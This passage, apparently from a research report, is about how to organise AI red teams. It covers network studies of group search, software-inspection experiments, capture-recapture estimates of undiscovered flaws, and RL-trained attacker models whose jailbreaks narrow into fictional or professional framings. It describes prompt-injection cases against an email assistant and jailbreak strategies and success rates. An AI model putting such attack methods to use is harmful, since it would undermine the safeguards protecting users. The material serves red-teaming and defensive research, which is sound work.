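Early contact does less harm if people use it to work together. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) simulates groups whose members can either copy a solution or combine their different perspectives to find one they couldn't otherwise reach. Slow networks did better when members mostly copied, and highly connected ones did better when members mostly collaborated. Highly connected groups could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later. For a red team, this could mean pairing a tester who knows the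 application with one who knows a particular kind of attack, and waiting until later to share finished attacks with the whole team.

### Facts and theories in a detective game

In the landscape studies, people share only solutions. Shore and colleagues separated facts from theories, the interpretations that combine facts into an answer. Groups of 16 had 25 minutes to work out the attacker, target, place and time of an imaginary terrorist attack. Each player started with two clues and could search for more by keyword once a minute. There were 69 to 83 clues in all, some useless or misleading.

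Players could send clues to their neighbours and see the answers their neighbours had entered. They earned 15 cents for every minute they had a correct answer entered, but nobody learned during the game whether an answer was correct.

The study covers 51 games on four networks. Two of the networks were highly clustered, meaning that a player's neighbours were mostly neighbours of each other. The table gives the study's estimates for a group playing its first game with the first set of clues.

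| Network | Links per player | Clustering (0 to 1) | Times each fact was found | Distinct theories | Group's pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four cliques of four | 3.5 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 35.1 | $3.92 |
| Four cliques in a hierarchy | 3.4 | 0.73 | 4.1 | 35.5 | $3.66 |
| Cliques rewired to add shortcuts | 3.6 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 41.2 | $3.56 |
| Ring | 2.0 | 0 | 4.8 | 41.3 | $3.26 |

Players in clusters knew what their neighbours had already found, so they wasted less effort looking for the same facts. They also copied each other's answers more. Among players who copied at all, those in clusters were more likely to copy wrong answers.

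The ring had both fewer links and less clustering, so the fairest comparison is between the four cliques and the rewired cliques. Clustering reduced repeated discoveries by about 5 percent and the number of distinct theories by about 15 percent. The four cliques still earned more, probably because each question had one right answer and collecting enough clues mattered more than considering many theories.

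A red team needs many ideas about where a system could fail, so one trying to increase coverage might reasonably prefer the less clustered network. However, more ideas may not lead to more types of attack that work, since the extra theories in the experiment were not additional correct answers.

### Sharing facts but holding back attacks

The results suggest that teams could share facts about a system and keep their working attacks to themselves. For the email assistant, they would tell each other that it reads incoming mail and can show links, but not which message produced a malicious link. Shore and colleagues similarly suggest that people share raw information widely within clusters but keep private the theories that guided their search.

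Every link in the experiment carried both clues and answers, so we can't tell whether groups that shared only clues would have avoided repeated work and also kept more theories. A red-team organiser could find out by giving some teams only facts and others both facts and attacks, then comparing how many distinct failure types each set of teams finds.

It may also be hard to share facts without revealing theories. Shore and colleagues point out that people's theories determine which facts they look for. For example, nobody looking for a better coating for electronics would research the sugar in fruit. So if a team reports that the assistant opens attachments automatically, the others can guess what that team plans to try. They may then start working on attachments too, although nobody has shared an attack.

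Copying a working attack doesn't spread mistakes the way copying an answer in the game could. If a team withholds one, other teams may repeat its work or lack a step they need. The case for withholding attacks is therefore strongest early in an exercise, when teams still have many of their own ideas to try.

Letting people share facts may not be enough, either. In a 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, which Smaldino and colleagues describe, university students had to choose the best applicant. Different students knew different things about the applicants, but most discussed only information that others had already shared. Red teams might do better with a written record to which each team must add what it has learned than with an open-ended meeting.

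### Groups with a few links between them

An organiser can also let people share freely within small groups but limit contact between groups. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2024) simulated this in *Group problem solving* with a two-armed bandit like Zollman's, in which one arm paid out 50 percent of the time and the other 49 percent. They first varied the size of the community and the share of possible links that were present.

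In communities of up to eight agents, fewer links meant better results after 2,000 rounds. Communities of twelve or more did best with about 35 percent of the possible links. With fewer, some agents did not learn in time which arm was better. After 10,000 rounds, the best proportion of links for the larger communities was closer to 20 percent, because good results had longer to spread.

They then divided 96 agents into tightly linked groups and redirected some of the links at random across the community. Groups of 12 to 24 agents did best, with about one link in ten redirected. The first few links between groups brought most of the improvement.

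Jonard and colleagues also found that communities with the same average success rate can carry very different risks. In communities of 48 agents, about 80 percent of agents chose the better arm after 2,000 rounds, both when links were very sparse and when 78 percent of the possible links were present. In every run with sparse links, more than half of the agents chose the better arm. With dense links, all the agents were right in about three quarters of the runs and all were wrong in the rest.

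The sparse community is much better for coverage, since only one team needs to report a failure, though scientists who care about the average might have little reason to prefer it. If the better arm is an attack type that works, someone in the sparse community is always using it, while the dense community misses it a quarter of the time.

### A general account and its exceptions

Smaldino and colleagues propose transient diversity as a general principle. It would explain many of these findings, since slow networks and intermittent contact both prolong the differences between members. Copying errors can also prolong these differences. In one simulation on NK landscapes, agents that copied a solution sometimes kept a digit of their own by mistake. Their groups found better solutions as the error rate rose, up to the highest rate tested, 50 percent.

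Smaldino and colleagues cite a study by Gomez and Lazer (2019), which found that the best way to arrange a group depends on how its members differ. If they have different starting beliefs, it helps to put like-minded people together, so that each part of the network can agree while the whole stays varied. If they have different skills, it helps to mix them, because the mix counteracts agreement within each part. A red-team organiser could apply both findings by giving each team its own area of the system and including a range of skills in each team.

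The principle doesn't hold for easy problems, and differences can be harmful when members want different things. The benefits of separate measures also don't simply add up. Several studies find that fast networks work better when something else keeps people's solutions different. This would help explain Mason and Watts's result, since their participants copied only partially and imprecisely.

### Language-model agents on the same networks

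*Collaborative Spatial Learning* repeats Mason and Watts's experiment with language models. Sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, searched a map of 101 by 101 points for 15 rounds. Each saw its own history and those of three neighbours. The study used the eight original networks and 60 landscapes at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 480 games per type of agent.

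With the standard prompt, the agents chose the exact centre of the map on 7,677 of their 7,680 first moves. They hadn't communicated, so this is a clear case of correlated search. A group of sixteen agents learned only as much from its first moves as one agent would have, and it spent the next few rounds spreading out.

The researchers then added one sentence to the first-round prompt, telling each agent to choose its starting point at random. The average payoff rose by 9.4 points out of 100. Groups came within a point of the highest possible payoff in 62 to 76 percent of games, depending on difficulty, compared with 25 to 54 percent under the standard prompt.

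The choice of network mattered much less. Agents with random starts earned more in faster networks, as people had, but the difference between the fastest and slowest networks was under 3 points. The network had no reliable effect on agents with the standard prompt. The study found no sign of the pattern that Lazer and Friedman's simulation would have predicted, in which slow networks become better as the landscapes get harder.

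The agents also copied more than people did. The study counted a guess as copied if it fell within three cells of a point that a neighbour had chosen in the previous round. By this measure, people copied 54 percent of the time, agents with the standard prompt 77 percent and agents with random starts 86 percent. By the last round, the average distance between two agents was 2 or 3 cells, compared with 10 between two people. With the agents this close together, it made little difference which of them could see each other.

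Frequent copying was not always a sign of good judgement. People who copied more tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was only 0.25 for agents with the standard prompt, which suggests that they often moved toward their neighbours largely regardless of the neighbours' payoffs. Two conventional search programs copied about as often as these agents, but their correlations were close to 0.9, and they came within a point of the maximum in more than 90 percent of games.

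These results come from one model, one basic prompt and one kind of task, and other models may spread out more readily. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a study in which groups of language models did best with moderately sparse links, so the pattern of links may matter more in other settings.

Anyone running several copies of one attacker model should check whether they all begin with the same attack before deciding which results each copy may see. On a map, agents can easily start in different places by each picking two random numbers. For attacks, somebody has to write a list of starting points, and attack types missing from that list may still go untried.

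## Software inspectors who work apart, and how to estimate what all of them missed

Since the 1970s, software companies have had several people inspect the same product for faults, and researchers have measured whether inspectors do better together or apart. These results apply to red teams more directly than the simulations do, because inspectors, like red teams, want a complete list of faults.

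### Looking alone before comparing notes

Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*, asked people to examine a user interface and list everything that might trouble its users. They ran four experiments, three with computer science students and one with readers of a Danish computer magazine. The average person found between 20 and 51 percent of the known problems, depending on the interface.

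Nielsen and Molich then drew thousands of random groups from these reports and pooled each group's lists. A group of five could expect to find about two thirds of the problems, and adding members beyond about ten helped little. Pooling worked because different people found different problems. Some of the worst evaluators found problems that most people missed, and some of the best overlooked easy ones.

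They recommend that evaluators finish their own reports before comparing notes, because people who start together might influence each other to look at the product in the same way. This is staged sharing, but the experiments didn't test it, since the groups existed only on paper and their members never worked together.

### What inspection meetings add

Research on inspection meetings comes closer to a test. In a traditional inspection, each reviewer reads a document alone before the team meets to discuss it. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives*, by McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, describes two earlier studies at AT&T that disagreed about how much the meetings contribute. Lawrence Votta examined 20 design inspections and found that only about 5 percent of the faults first came up at the meeting. A later study of more than 100 code inspections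 put the share at 33 percent, but it varied widely. No new faults came up at many of those meetings, while at some the share was as high as 80 percent.

One possible reason is that some developers used their time alone to learn the code and waited until the meeting to look for faults. Meetings also gave people a second chance to look. Where the notes were detailed enough to tell, only 30 percent of the new faults came from a visible discussion.

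McCarthy and colleagues therefore tested what happens when reviewers search alone a second time instead of meeting. In spring 1995, 21 graduate students in teams of three inspected two software specifications. Teams whose members searched alone twice found 46 percent of the known faults. Teams whose members searched alone and then met found 23 percent, and teams that did all their searching at the meeting found 19 percent.

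Part of the gap arose because four of the five inspections without a meeting used the specification in which teams found more faults whatever their method. But teams without meetings also did best on each specification separately. They found 47 percent of the faults in one, against 38 and 29 percent for the other two methods, and 42 percent in the other, against 23 and 15 percent. There were only 13 inspections, so the exact figures don't mean much.

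Larger studies found no advantage for meetings either. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on this research, describes a repetition with 27 professional developers in which the teams without meetings again found the most faults. The slides also list 5 of 42 faults that teams with meetings found more often, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) compared the two methods in 24 groups of three. Meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects. Porter and Johnson reanalysed their two separate experiments together in *Assessing Software Review Meetings* (1997) and found many striking similarities.

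A meeting can even shorten the list of faults, because inspectors sometimes fail to mention faults they found alone. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared what the members of 31 teams had found alone with what each team reported after its meeting. The pooled individual lists were significantly better for all classes of defect.

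Meetings helped remove false positives (reported faults that weren't faults). Johnson and Tjahjono's groups reported fewer false positives when they met, and according to the slides, the method without meetings produced the most. Members of a red team could therefore search separately, then meet to check their findings. Some findings will need checking because a chatbot can produce instructions for a crime that look dangerous but don't work.

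These experiments don't settle whether teams should exchange written findings. McCarthy and colleagues didn't test teams that read each other's lists and then went back to searching alone, as many red teams would.

Giving each person something different to look for may help more. In another experiment in the slides, with 48 students and 21 professionals, some reviewers each followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, and the class varied within the team. They found more of the faults they were looking for than other reviewers did, and just as many of the rest. Their procedures were also more systematic than the usual checklists, which may explain some of the improvement.

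### How much several searchers should find

If each of n inspectors has a probability p of finding a fault, and they search independently, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^n. Together they should find 1 − (1 − p)^n of the faults. Five inspectors who each find 30 percent of the faults should together find 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent.

Nielsen and Molich's data show how far off this formula can be. The last column below gives the formula's result for the average person in each of their experiments.

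| Interface | Evaluators | Known problems | Found by one person | Predicted for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public information service | 37 students | 52 | 51% | 97% |
| Telephone directory, designed for the test | 77 magazine readers | 30 | 38% | 91% |
| Savings bank's telephone service | 34 students | 48 | 26% | 78% |
| Bus information by telephone | the same 34 students | 34 | 20% | 67% |

The predictions average 83 percent, well above the two thirds that Nielsen and Molich give for groups of five. The gap probably arose because some problems were much harder to find than others. For example, 95 percent of evaluators noticed that the directory erased the number a user had just typed, but only 12 percent noticed that the bus service organised some information by company department instead of by bus number. The evaluators worked alone, so they can't have caused the gap by influencing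 each other.

Suppose that half of a system's flaws are easy to find and half are hard, so that any one inspector has a 50 percent chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10 percent chance of finding each hard one. The average is still 30 percent, but five inspectors will find 97 percent of the easy flaws and only 41 percent of the hard ones. That is 69 percent overall, instead of the 83 percent they would find if every flaw had a 30 percent chance of being found.

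Nielsen (1992), in *Finding usability problems through heuristic evaluation*, found that evaluators were more likely to notice major usability problems than minor ones, so the problems they missed tended to be less serious. Red teams can't count on this, because a dangerous attack may require expertise that few testers have.

Coverage also falls when inspectors search in similar ways. If three of the five inspectors run the same tool in the same way, they count as one inspector, and the group's expected coverage falls from 83 to 66 percent. Maintainers of the Linux kernel have seen shared tools lead to duplicate reports on their private security list.

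Repeating a search won't reveal a flaw that the searcher always misses. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) tested language models against the findings of a conventional code scanner, which covered 17 types of weakness. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, found every example of ten types and none of four others. Running it again would probably not help with those four, however good its average. The scanner's findings were the answer key, so the comparison can't show how many weaknesses the scanner missed.

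An organiser can measure how much searchers complement each other by comparing their combined results with the best searcher's results. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes this comparison for jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Suppose the best version of an attack works on 40 of 100 test prompts. If all the versions together work on 45, the others add little, but if they work on 80, the others succeed on many prompts where the best one fails.

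### Estimating how many flaws remain

To work out coverage, an organiser has to estimate the total number of flaws. Biologists face the same problem when they count animals, and they often use capture–recapture to solve it. They catch some animals, mark them and let them go. Later they catch some more and see how many have marks. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the population.

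The same reasoning works for flaws. Suppose team A finds 30 flaws and team B finds 24, with 12 on both lists. Team A found half of the flaws on B's list. If B's list is a fair sample of all the flaws, A has found half of them, so there are about 60. The formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap, which gives 30 × 24 / 12 = 60. The teams have found 42 different flaws between them, so about 18 remain undiscovered.

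This works only if the teams search independently. The table shows what happens if there are 60 flaws but B has read A's list before searching.

| How B uses A's list | Flaws on both lists | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Flaws that seem to remain | Flaws that do remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees it | 12 | 42 | 60 | 18 | 18 |
| Tries similar attacks | 20 | 34 | 36 | 2 | 26 |
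| Avoids what A found | 4 | 50 | 180 | 130 | 10 |

When B follows A, the search looks almost finished although 26 flaws remain. When B avoids A's findings, the two teams find the most flaws, but the estimate makes their search look the least complete. An organiser who relied on these estimates would stop too early in the first case and might extend the search needlessly in the second.

The solution is to save each team's list before the teams share anything and base the estimate on those saved lists. Staged sharing makes this easy. If the teams have to share from the start, the organiser could keep one team apart and see how many of its findings the others already have.

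Small overlaps make the estimate unstable even when teams work apart. If B's list had 3 flaws in common with A's instead of 4, the estimate would rise from 180 to 240. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that the simple formula is biased in small samples and mentions a common correction, the Chapman estimator. It adds one to each list's count and to the overlap before dividing, then subtracts one from the result. This lowers the estimate of 180 to 154 and barely changes the estimate of 60, but it doesn't correct for sharing.

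Unequal difficulty lowers the estimate much as copying does, because teams that haven't communicated still tend to find the same easy flaws. Suppose a system has 25 easy flaws, which each team has an 80 percent chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, which each team has a 10 percent chance of finding. On average, each of two teams finds 20 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and their lists share 16 easy flaws and 1 hard one. The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 17, or about 53, when the true number is 125.

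### How well the estimates have worked

Stephen Eick and colleagues first applied capture–recapture to software inspections in 1992, but they couldn't check their estimates because they didn't know how many faults the designs contained. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used eight documents with between 15 and 29 known defects. Six to eight professionals at a NASA centre had read each document alone. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from these readers and applied six estimation formulas to each team's findings.

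Most estimates were too low, and none of the formulas was accurate enough for teams of two or three inspectors. The recommended formula, the jackknife, counts how many inspectors found each defect and allows for some defects being harder to find than others. With three inspectors, its median estimate was 27 percent too low. Some other formulas had smaller typical errors but sometimes produced absurd results, including one estimate 15 times the true number. With four or five inspectors, the jackknife's median error was small, though individual estimates still varied widely.

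These inspectors had neither worked together nor specialised, so red teams that share tools and findings should expect worse estimates. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found that broken assumptions lead to underestimates, and proposed correcting them with experience from earlier inspections. Padberg's *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections* (2002) called the existing estimates "far too unreliable".

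One partial remedy is to estimate easy and hard flaws separately. Briand and colleagues report that this improved the estimates in simulations in Vander Wiel and Votta's *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods* (1993). A red team could make one estimate for attacks that need a single message and another for attacks with several steps. It could also ask the testers how much they think they have missed. In a study that Briand and colleagues cite, inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and their guesses had a median error of zero.

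Another approach is to plant known flaws in a test version of the system. If the teams find 8 of 10 planted flaws and 40 real ones, they have probably found about 80 percent of the real flaws, so about 10 remain. This estimate doesn't depend on the overlap between teams, so it can work even if they share everything. The planted flaws have to be as hard to find as the real ones, though, and software engineers who tried this method in the 1970s and 1980s had trouble making them hard enough.

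### Early uses with AI systems

Researchers have started to use capture–recapture in work on AI. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites one study that used it to estimate how complete a language-model security audit was. In another study, language models looked for labelling errors, and the estimates were too imprecise to be more useful than a simple count.

Theodoro's own experiments estimate how many of an AI agent's actions are missing from every log. A separate record held the true number, so Theodoro could check each estimate. In the main test, the method gave a range that should contain the true number 95 percent of the time, and the range contained it in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs failed integrity checks. Counting them all as failures lowers the success rate from 97 to 90 percent.

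The method did much worse in some simulations where the logs tended to omit the same actions. In one, the range contained the true number only 19 percent of the time, yet it was barely wider than before, and a user could not have seen the problem from the result. A red-team organiser likewise can't tell from two lists whether the teams overlap because they have found nearly everything or because they think alike.

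Another method uses how often each attack type has appeared. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts it from Good–Turing estimation, which estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new type. The basic estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If 10 types have appeared exactly once in 200 successful attacks, the next success has about a 5 percent chance of being a new type.

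Copying distorts this estimate as well. If other teams repeat all ten of those attacks, no type has appeared only once, and the estimate falls to zero even though nobody has searched anywhere new. The organiser should therefore leave attacks that a team copied from someone else's report out of the estimate.

### When two attacks count as one flaw

Every estimate in this section depends on deciding which findings are the same. In Briand and colleagues' study, inspectors sometimes noticed one defect in different places and described it differently, so two people merged the duplicates in their lists. Matching findings is harder with attacks on AI systems, because there is often no faulty line of code to point to.

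Suppose one team gets the email assistant to show a malicious link by hiding instructions in a message, and another does it by hiding them in an attachment. The organiser would count two flaws by hiding place, but only one by underlying weakness, since in both cases the assistant confuses instructions with text. *ASPIRE* (2026), an automated red-teaming system for AI agents, sorts its findings by the harm they cause, the method of attack and where the attacker hid the instructions, and a search can look varied by one of these measures but narrow by another.

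The choice can change an estimate as much as sharing does. If the organiser in the earlier example fails to match 4 of the 12 flaws that both teams found, the overlap falls to 8 and the estimated total rises from 60 to 90. Very broad categories lower the estimate. If there are only eight categories and both teams have found something in each, the estimate is eight and the search seems complete, even though the categories might contain flaws that neither team found.

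Theodoro's tests show how much careful matching matters. In one set of simulations, the range contained the true number of actions 95 percent of the time when each action had an exact identifier. Attacks don't have such identifiers, and when the method had to match records by what the action did, the range contained the true number only 40 percent of the time, because the method often counted different actions as the same one.

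An organiser can measure how similar two attacks are instead of deciding whether they are the same. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does this by breaking jailbreaks into components and ignoring any component that all of them use. If two attacks each have three remaining components and share two of them, they have four distinct components between them, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. If both attacks have equal weight, they count as 1.33 attacks instead of 2. This prevents a team from inflating its results with small variations, but two attacks that share no components may still exploit the same weakness.

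The most useful rule for the people who repair the system is probably to count two attacks as one flaw if a single repair stops both. Nobody can apply this rule until there is a repair to test, so the first count has to be provisional. Until then, an organiser could calculate the estimate twice, with a strict and a loose rule for merging attacks, and report both numbers. After a repair, developers can try every known attack again and count the ones it stopped as one flaw.

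## Attacker models whose attacks narrow during training

An attacker model can narrow its search without seeing anyone else's results, because training makes it more likely to repeat its own successful attacks. Developers use these attacks to train the next version of their models, so the narrowing can also affect those models.

### How an attacker model learns

Most of these attackers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to do what scored well. A common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The attacker writes a group of attacks that all aim at the same harmful request. A second model, the defender, answers each attack, and a third, the judge, marks whether the attack succeeded. Each attack then gets an advantage, which compares its score with the scores of its group:

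A = (r − m) / s

Here r is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, m is the group's average score, and s is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and attacks with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of 16 attacks succeed. Then m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 attacks succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

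The formula doesn't account for how an attack worked. If three of the four successful attacks use a story and the fourth uses a translation request, the update pushes the model toward stories three times and toward translation requests once. The next group will probably contain more stories, and so more stories that succeed.

An attack type can also become rarer while it still works. Suppose a group has eight stories, of which five succeed, and eight translations, of which four succeed. The average advantage is +0.13 for the stories and −0.13 for the translations. Because the formula compares attacks with the group's average and not with zero, training will tend to make translations rarer, even though half of them worked and a red team that cared about coverage would keep both types.

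### Microsoft's AdvGRPO

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, a Microsoft method for training attackers and defenders with GRPO. The attackers were Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. At first only the attacker learned, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the defender. In a later co-training stage, an attacker and a small Qwen defender took turns learning. Training raised the largest attacker's single-message success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23 to 79 percent on test requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests.

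The attacks also narrowed to a few framings. In the samples printed by Bullwinkel and colleagues, the attacker almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or a crime novel. They tried two ways of keeping the model's word choice more random. One changed neither the variety of the attacks nor their success rate. The other added settings such as documentaries and training courses, but it cut the success rate from 84 to 73 percent, and every sampled attack still put the request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario. They concluded that the attacker had lost variety in its strategies and that more varied wording could not restore it.

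AdvGRPO rewarded more than success. Its judge graded how harmful and detailed each answer was and also scored the attack itself, partly on how well it followed an assigned strategy. The attack score may have encouraged similar attacks. Either way, adding reward terms did not prevent the narrowing when none of them measured variety.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow attacks left their defender weak against other kinds. On HarmBench, another standard set of requests, attacks on the co-trained defender succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, the same as for a defender trained with a rival method, AdvGame. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks people had used in the wild, attacks on the co-trained defender succeeded 24.0 percent of the time, compared with 10.3 percent for AdvGame. The two methods differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't show that the narrow attacks caused the gap.

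*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the suspicion more directly, using attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, like the malicious message to the email assistant. The researchers ran two existing attacker methods, collected the successful attacks from each, and trained separate defenders on the two collections. With one defender model, the first method had succeeded on 69 percent of the training tasks and the second on only 33 percent. But the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks then succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the defender trained on the first method's larger collection, and on 11 of 40 against the other.

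The more successful attacker produced the weaker defender in three of four such comparisons. In two of those three, and in the fourth, which went the other way, the defenders differed by only one or two tasks out of 40, so most of the evidence comes from a single pair of defenders.

He and colleagues also checked whether the attackers kept finding new strategies. At intervals during training, they listed the strategies in all the successful attacks so far and had a language model grade how well the list explained attacks from an unfamiliar source. One attacker's grade soon levelled off, and the other's stagnated or fell after the first two intervals. Both attackers kept finding successful attacks, but their strategies did not explain any more of the unfamiliar ones. Both methods included measures to keep attacks varied, but these were based on wording, which an attacker can change without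 changing its strategy.

Other training methods have the same problem. In examples from *Active Attacks* (2025), the attacks from a model trained with REINFORCE, an older method, narrowed severely, and two methods meant to encourage variety still produced attacks in a single category of harm.

### Three runs and a measure of variety

Tava tried to reproduce AdvGRPO's narrowing in three training runs, this time with success as the only reward, and found that success rose as variety fell. The attacker was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini. In each iteration, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, 1,536 in all, and then updated once. The defender updated after every second iteration. Each run included 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates.

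Tava measured variety with a ratio called attack diversity retention. A program turns each attack into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and attacks with similar content have embeddings that are close together. The attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 requests that it did not train on, and Tava averages the distance between the embeddings of every pair of attacks on the same request. Retention is this average divided by the average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and a higher value means they are more spread out. In the second run, for example, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so retention was 0.60.

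In a final check on newly written attacks, retention was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs, while first-attempt success had risen by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points. In the first two runs, retention rose before it fell. It reached 1.41 after one update in the first run and stayed above 1 for eight updates, and it reached 1.66 after two updates in the second. An organiser who checked variety only at the start of training would have thought it was improving.

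Tava stopped after 12 rounds partly because of the budget and partly because retention had fallen clearly below 0.75, the threshold set in advance, in all three runs. Stopping at such a point can catch a temporary dip and make the decline look larger or more certain than it is. In the first run, retention had already risen from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. The final check can't rule out a temporary dip because its new attacks came from the same models at the same point in training. A fourth run, in Tava's later study, is somewhat reassuring because retention reached 0.55 after the same number of updates.

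Part of the decline occurs because the attacks became longer during training, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, final retention rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72.

It is harder to say how many attack types the attacker lost. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the embeddings of two attacks are when the attacks share a strategy, a harmful request or both. With one set of strategies and one embedding program, the average similarity was 0.72 when both were the same, 0.65 when only the strategies differed and 0.35 when only the requests differed, so it depended more on the request than on the strategy. Tava avoids much of this problem by comparing attacks on the same request. Even so, by *CoFiBreak*'s figures, an attacker that went from using a different strategy every time to using only one would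 keep about 80 percent of the distance between its attacks. A fall to 0.63 therefore suggests that attacks with the same strategy also became more alike, though Tava used a different embedding program.

The mix of attack types also suggests narrowing. Across the three runs, hypothetical framing (including fiction and thought experiments) grew from 14 percent of successes in the first three updates to 63 percent in the last three. But the runs ended with very different mixes. In the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79 percent of successes in the first run, while four families each made up between 17 and 32 percent in the third. Both runs had a final retention of 0.63. Retention is therefore a useful warning that attacks are becoming alike, but it can't replace a count of attack types.

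### Six possible causes

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the point in the loop where narrowing begins. The study compared three new runs: one with co-training as before, one with a fixed defender, and one with co-training in which the attacker learned at half the usual rate.

| Run | Retention at iteration 12 | Retention at iteration 24 | Share of attacks that worked at iteration 24 |
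|---|---|---|---|
| Co-training | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

Attacks narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen, which is evidence against the explanation that they narrow because the defender learns to refuse most of them. By iteration 24 the first two runs had almost the same retention, so updating the defender seems to delay narrowing without preventing it. Tava checked six possible causes against the records of these runs and the three earlier ones.

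| Possible cause | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The defender learns to refuse some attacks, leaving fewer that work | Attacks narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen | Delays narrowing by about six iterations but is not necessary for it |
| Some attacks work more often for reasons unrelated to training | Attacks closest to an earlier success worked 10 to 15 points more often than others | Present in every run; source unknown |
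| The reward makes successful attacks more common, which leads to more successes of the same kind | Successful attacks were closer together than attacks in general in all 72 updates of the earlier runs | Fits the records; not tested directly |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks, which might be a skewed sample | The selected attacks closely resembled the rest | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range | The run at half the learning rate had only small updates but lost about 30 percent of its variety | Ruled out as the main cause |
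| The measure mistakes longer attacks for less varied ones | Allowing for length raised final retention by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the decline |

The second and third causes could work together, with small differences in success determining which attacks the attacker favors and the reward amplifying those differences. In the co-trained run, one four-word opening appeared in 7 to 16 percent of attacks during iterations 7 to 11, and the most common opening appeared in 83 to 88 percent during the last four iterations. Over the last six iterations, attacks with the most common opening worked 62 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the others. As in the example of the stories and translations, the attacker had almost abandoned alternatives that still worked about half the time.

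The evidence that the reward causes the narrowing is still circumstantial. None of the runs changed the reward, which would have tested this directly, and Tava did not measure whether an update made a particular successful attack more likely. In the three earlier runs, the attack families that were overrepresented among successes in one iteration did not reliably grow in the next, which counts against the explanation.

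Each condition also had only one run, with one random seed. The co-trained and frozen-defender conditions were identical until the first defender update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. The co-trained run may also have been unusually varied at iteration 12. The three earlier co-trained runs had values of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 then, so the usual gap from a frozen defender may be nearer 0.2 than 0.4. The frozen-defender run was still well below all four co-trained runs.

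It isn't clear why updating the defender helped. Resembling an earlier success helped an attack about as much just after a defender update as at other times. This is surprising, because a defender that has learned to refuse the attacker's usual attacks would be expected to make it try different ones, as repairs do for human red teams. Each update was small, and a more thorough one might have had more effect.

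### One learner compared with a research community

In a complete network, where everyone sees everyone else's results, a clear success soon attracts everyone. An attacker model is an extreme case, because its 1,536 attacks are like the work of 1,536 searchers who all learn from the same results before any of them tries again. Rewarding only success therefore narrows the model's attacks, much as dense communication narrows the search in a research community. An organiser can't counter this by removing links between searchers, because one model writes all the attacks.

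The model also gets little new evidence about attacks it rarely tries, much as Zollman's agents learn nothing more about a treatment they have stopped using. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) points out that as a solution becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a batch and its expected effect on training approach zero. An attack type that makes up 1 percent of the attacker's output has about a 15 percent chance of appearing in a group of 16 outputs. At 0.1 percent, the chance is under 2 percent, so the attacker will rarely rediscover that the attack works, however effective it is.

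They tested this outside red teaming, on puzzles and programming tasks with several correct solutions, so they could count distinct solutions instead of measuring distances between texts. In 14 of 15 comparisons, a model's solutions were less varied after training than before.

Zollman's agents converge too early when bad luck misleads them, but an attacker model can narrow without any mistake, even when two attack types work equally well. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026), the push an option gets from training equals its current probability multiplied by its advantage. Suppose stories make up 30 percent of attacks and translations 20 percent, both always work, and everything else fails. The average score is 0.5, so both types have an advantage of 0.5 (leaving out the division by s). Stories get a push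 of 0.15 and translations get 0.10, so the gap between them widens.

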